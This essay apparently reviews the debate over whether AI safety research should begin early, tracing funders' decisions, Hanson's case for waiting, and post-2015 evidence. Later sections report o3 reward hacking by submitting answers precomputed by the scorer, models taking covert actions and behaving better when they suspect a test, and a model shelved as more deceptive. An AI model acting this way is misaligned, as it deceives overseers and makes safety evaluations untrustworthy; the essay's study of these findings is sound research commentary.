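Anyone who trusted the expert survey should also have used a probability ratio higher than 0.22, because a median of 2040 puts a good part of the probability before 2035, when the "soon" period ends. Given the survey's dates, the case for direct work on early AI is stronger than the figure of 3.3 implies.

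Cotton-Barratt's argument for immediate research is better than most of what Alexander offered, but it recommends somewhat different research. Cotton-Barratt thought that people preparing for early AI might have to make assumptions about what it would look like, so that at least some cases would be solved in time, while Alexander wanted problems general enough to remain relevant however the design changed. Cotton-Barratt also saw why few people would volunteer. If the chance of early AI is 1%, the work will look pointless afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases, and it's hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on it.

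### How a large funder decided

Much like Ord, GiveWell worried in its August 2015 report that early efforts might prove redundant or comparatively inefficient. It thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand.

GiveWell weighed this against several other considerations. Some risks might come sooner, since many of the surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years. A mature research effort might be needed years before advanced AI existed, and building one could take a long time. GiveWell also expected work on long-term safety to overlap with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it might be useful even if it did nothing for the distant future. The report was a "shallow overview", for which staff spend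 a fixed amount of time on a subject, and it made no commitment.

In 2016, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky, who led the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy would commit more to it than to any other cause, mainly in senior staff time. Karnofsky had long thought the subject important and neglected, but had hesitated because he doubted it was tractable. He had put significant weight on the argument that the important approaches to AI would eventually be so different from current ones that technical work done now would very probably be irrelevant. Alexander's commenters had made the same argument, using the example of Turing's punch cards.

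Karnofsky gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he now thought there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the old argument is much weaker if AI comes that soon. Second, after talking to more people about open technical problems, he believed substantial work was worth doing however long AI took. The first reason resembles Cotton-Barratt's, because a funder can concentrate on the early scenario even if it is not the most likely one. The second contradicts Ord's estimate more directly. One problem Karnofsky described was Alexander's wireheading, put in engineering terms.

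Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is broader than human-level AI, since a machine could transform science without being able to do most jobs. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%". He called that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was over a century away.

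Karnofsky based his 10% estimate mostly on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He gave less weight to surveys, which he suspected of collecting off-the-cuff answers. The advisers had worked with three other young researchers to list the core problems that AI still had to solve. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky admitted that his advisers were friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample. The group had not published its list, so outsiders could not check the most important evidence for his estimate.

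He and his colleagues approached 35 researchers, making a particular effort to include sceptics, and 25 agreed to talk. He found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined, much as Dreyfus had refused to fill in the survey, so the conversations may make the field look more sympathetic than it was.

Karnofsky supported field-building because he wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks, and he thought philanthropists were especially well placed to support a field steadily while it grew. Even if the research they funded proved useless, the people would still be there when the danger was nearer. He added that such a community would be hard to build without concrete technical problems for its members to work on. Ord had allowed for early research for the same reason. By 2016,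 the case for spending money immediately rested partly on the value of direct research and partly on the reasons Ord had given for postponing most of it.

Karnofsky listed reasons he might be wrong, including that he and his advisers might be in an echo chamber and that well-funded AI laboratories might do all the necessary work anyway. He also accepted that catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, which would make early work look like a poor use of resources.

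### Did the post persuade anyone?

The documents give no evidence that Alexander's essay influenced Karnofsky's decision the following year. GiveWell's 2015 report does not list Alexander among its sources. Those sources include Bostrom's book, essays by Yudkowsky and Steinhardt, and two posts by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why, which GiveWell recommended as an accessible introduction.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky described how his views had changed, also without mentioning Alexander. When he first met people worried about AI in 2007, he took the lack of support from experts as a sign that experts had good counterarguments. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in machine learning, he began to suspect that most of them had simply not thought about it. He expected researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*,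 and was very surprised when it was well received. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that the problem was real, by early 2015, months before Alexander's post. He was still unsure whether it was still neglected and how soon AI might come. In a shorter account, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky said he had gone from sceptic to advocate.

A blog post can influence people who never cite it, and safety researchers did read Alexander. The Future of Life Institute republished his *Should AI Be Open?* in December 2015, and his later Slate Star Codex review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* noted that the blog had an entry in the book's index. These are signs of the blog's standing, but they are little evidence of the influence of "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" itself. The online *Timeline of AI safety* mentions Wait But Why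 in its summary of 2015 as an example of the subject's move into the mainstream.

Alexander wondered whether essays of this kind changed anybody's mind. In September 2016 he was writing another one, and before promoting it he wanted to know whether existing essays were better. In *AI Persuasion Experiment* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), he invited readers to take part, especially those who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid.

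More than three thousand people took part in Alexander's persuasion experiment. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes how he assigned each of them one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: one of Urban's posts, a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. To check whether giving a first answer affected the second, he had about half the participants answer the questions both before and after reading, and found no visible difference.

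Concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of each AI essay were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of the placebo, but the differences between the four AI essays were not significant. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Concern rose by 0.8 points among people who had known only a little about the subject, which was not clearly different from the rise among everyone else. Readers of Alexander's own draft were somewhat underrepresented among those whose concern rose by three points or more, and he suggested that people send their friends the Wait But Why essay.

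Alexander did not test the 2015 post, but the scores on narrower questions are relevant to it. After reading, people rated the likelihood that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years at an average of 7.3 out of 10, but the likelihood that it would do so within one year at only 5.2. Hard takeoff, one of his three reasons for not waiting, was among the claims readers found least convincing. None of his published results concerned whether research should start early, the part of his argument that people had disputed most in 2015.

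A commenter pointed out that participants could easily tell whether they had the placebo, and might have raised their scores out of politeness towards a blogger they liked. Alexander answered that some placebo readers seemed puzzled about what their essay had to do with AI. But the participants were still readers of his blog; 60% already knew the subject fairly well and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. Another commenter counted 3,627 people in the first round and 2,347 in the second. If those who dropped out were the least persuaded, the effect after a month was smaller than it looked.

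## The case for waiting and the evidence since 2015

The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the future of AI with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, made a fuller case for waiting than Ng or LeCun had. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepted that AI would one day be a big part of the world and would then deserve a good deal of work, but he objected to doing that work long beforehand. He argued that anyone who wants to start early needs a special reason, because people will know more later about how AI works and how it fits into the economy, and money they save in the meantime will pay for more research.

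Hanson knew of one belief that would make it necessary to prepare at once. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to overtake everything else so suddenly that nobody could correct it afterwards, much as in Alexander's hard takeoff. Hanson doubted this because innovation is rarely "lumpy", his word for progress that comes in a few big jumps. Suppose AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come in any year, it has a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which is enough to justify some preparation. If it depends on thousands of small advances and researchers are only halfway through them, they are far less likely to finish within five years.

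As evidence, he pointed out that the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the most cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of all citations. Citations are a weak measure, because how often researchers mention an idea may have little to do with how much it improved a machine. He granted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a jump, but thought it no more unusual than other jumps in seventy years of computing.

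Hanson also expected dangers to become visible in time. Engineers study accidents that have never happened, but they do it with the design of a particular nuclear plant in front of them. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) gives the example of an AI that schedules taxis. If it stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that took over a whole firm would be like managers who stop answering to the owners, and owners already have ways to guard against that. This argument works for an AI that fails visibly, but it is less help against a treacherous turn, in which the AI runs the taxis well until the firm can no longer replace it. Hanson's answer would be that other AIs, which people could use as advisers and rivals, would keep it in check.

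Hanson thought field-building was premature too. He compared it to asking people in the year 1000 to set up a field for the study of nuclear war. He still wanted somebody to keep asking whether the time had come, and thought ten people might be enough for this and a hundred probably would be. By that standard the field of early 2015 was not too big. AI Impacts estimated that it spent $1.75 million in 2014, which cannot have paid for many more than a couple of dozen people. Hanson was more bothered by the tens of thousands of amateurs who talked only about AI when they talked about the future. He feared that the public would get used to false alarms and ignore a real one.

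### The hundred-year premise

Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted surveys like the one Alexander used, because researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything. He preferred to ask people who had spent twenty years on one problem how much progress they had seen in that time, since they remembered all the obstacles that remained.

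The inconsistency was real, but his own method gave a worse answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

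METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are also mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. METR added some that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

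Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of that year AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything, which is well beyond what the 2014 survey meant by human-level AI. They have long expected AI to arrive early and may be wrong again, but lately the usual mistake has been to expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

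Hanson said that people should build a field just before they need it. That rule no longer supports waiting, because nobody can still plan on having the century he expected. A student who began a doctorate in 2015 would have finished in about 2020, about seven years before the date Lifland and colleagues now expect, so 2015 was about as late as one would want to start.

Hanson was closer to right about how lumpy progress would be. It has mostly been steady, with several companies close together. But he mistakenly treated steady progress as slow. When ability grows tenfold in a year, people can watch every step and still have very little time to respond.

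### The sample problems in real systems

Alexander thought most systems that learn from reward were too weak to cheat, although the simple program in his own anecdote had hacked its test. Later evidence fits the anecdote better. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR found cheating by o3, a model OpenAI had released that spring, in 8 of 1,087 attempts at general software tasks and in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at AI research tasks. The research tasks often let the model see how METR would score it. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and submitted that instead.

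This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the job. It is milder than wireheading, since o3 did not take control of its own reward, but it shows that a system far short of superintelligence will use a shortcut when it finds one.

The same experiment is also relevant to the evil genie problem. When the METR researchers asked o3 whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no all ten times. Pinker was right that AI could understand what people meant, and Alexander's early worry about misread orders has mostly faded. But o3's behaviour quite closely matches his later worry that a machine could understand an order and still do something else.

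Training can narrow the gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI's researchers used it to make InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The AI researcher Richard Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* (2026) that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger, which OpenAI had trained only on examples of good answers. Nobody had to write down human values as a formula. Researchers needed a working language model to discover this, which supports Hanson's argument.

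The decision theory problem has not mattered yet. There is no well-known case of anyone taking over an AI with a Pascal-style threat. Language models learn from human writing and do not normally choose by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, so they may have picked up the human habit of ignoring such threats. Alexander had counted on AI using both reward learning and formal decision-making, but today's AI uses reward learning and, so far, very little formal decision-making. Hanson thought the people worried about AI had usefully extended decision theory in neglected directions, but he valued this as scholarship, whether or not it helped with AI.

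### Testing models that suspect a test

Alexander's treacherous turn depends on an AI behaving well because people are watching. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied a weak form of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, such as lying about work or secretly breaking a rule, and trained o3 to reason about written principles against deception before it acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test.

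However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. They misbehaved less when the researchers made them more aware of this possibility, and more when the researchers made them less aware of it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear once a model is doing real work.

As far as anyone can tell, none of these models was waiting for a chance to seize power. The behaviour appeared early, in systems that people could still examine and retrain, which is what McAllester had hoped for from a test bed. But the behaviour also makes the test bed less trustworthy, as Alexander had warned. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more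 deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The tests catch some bad models, but a company cannot know how many they miss.

Hard takeoff has not happened so far. Ngo, who is critical of nearly everyone in the field, thinks Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who predicted a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, has been proved right. Good's loop of self-improvement may have started, though. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot properly check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

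AI could speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he did before. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour may be of little use once that runs short. Anthropic's doubling of pace rules out the view that this shortage stops any speed-up from the start, but it could still limit progress later. Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that superintelligence will quickly follow.

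### What the early work achieved

The field grew after 2015 much as Alexander had hoped. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. People bitterly dispute whether their work made AI safer overall.

In his history, Ngo, who worked at OpenAI himself, accuses alignment researchers of speeding up the technology they were worried about. By his account, Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed human feedback training in simple simulated environments, then applied it to language models. Amodei pushed for larger models, arguing in part that safety research needed them. Another team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Some of its members justified this as alignment work, saying that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT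 and InstructGPT, and its launch in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano has defended the work. Ngo quotes him as arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Christiano also argued that holding back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. Ngo answers the first point with the InstructGPT comparison and with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says lacked this training and behaved erratically. He answers the second by saying that people used the same reasoning to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that a shortage of something else would slow progress.

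Ngo has the stronger argument in the second exchange. In the first, the comparison shows that people liked a model's answers more after training on human feedback than after training on examples alone, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would have flopped without the feedback. Other companies might have released something similar a year or two later. Ngo's main complaint is that the movement has never held anyone responsible, even though it may have achieved the opposite of its aim. He does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

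If Ngo is even partly right, the 2015 debate overlooked the possibility that safety research could bring advanced AI sooner. Cotton-Barratt's model treats the probability of early AI as fixed, and Alexander assumed that finishing any step of safety work early would only help. The kind of work Alexander described, on Pascal's Wager and the design of minds, carried less risk of speeding up AI than training large models did. Ngo now favours agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and choose. It is the closest descendant of Alexander's programme, but it has not so far supplied the methods that companies use to train their models.

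Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has a stronger claim to be useful. Chris Olah, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, did much to create the field and later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The exercise was artificial, and the training data gave the successful teams a large advantage.

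Companies would probably have studied how their models work internally even without a safety movement, because customers dislike products that nobody can explain. They might have started later, or asked only the questions that customers cared about. Nobody can check this by rerunning the decade without the movement, and Ngo's case against the movement has the same problem.

### Whether to wait now

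Hanson's argument now has a new form. If AI will soon do research much faster than people can, perhaps people should leave some of the work to it. Suppose a project would take two years at today's pace, and in a year's time AI makes researchers four times as fast. A team that waits a year will then need six months and finish in month 18. A team that starts immediately will be halfway through after a year and finish in month 15. Waiting delays the result by three months but saves the team nine months of work, so it makes sense if the team has something better to do and the result is not urgent.

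The best projects to postpone are those that AI is getting good at, such as programming and mathematics with proofs that a computer can check. Philosophical judgement is a worse candidate, given how models did on METR's tasks, and somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving. So the case for human work now has held up better for the conceptual part of Alexander's programme than for the technical part, although the conceptual part has had less practical effect.

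Some safety work cannot wait for AIs that can do research, because it is about whether people can trust those AIs. A model that cheats when it sees the scoring code may also cheat on safety research, where mistakes are harder to spot than in a program that either runs or crashes. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position.

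The forecasts are also too unstable to justify basing every plan on one year. Less than three months before METR's report on Anthropic, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a less than 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from the report. A new doctoral student will be no help if the group is right about 2027, but could be very useful if AI research hits the shortage of computing power that Davidson describes. Someone with ten years' experience can help in either case and has the most reason to work on the early one, as Cotton-Barratt argued when the early case was still less likely.

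Lifland and colleagues would rather postpone the deadline through an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. In 2015 Alexander could still say that neither side wanted to ban anything.
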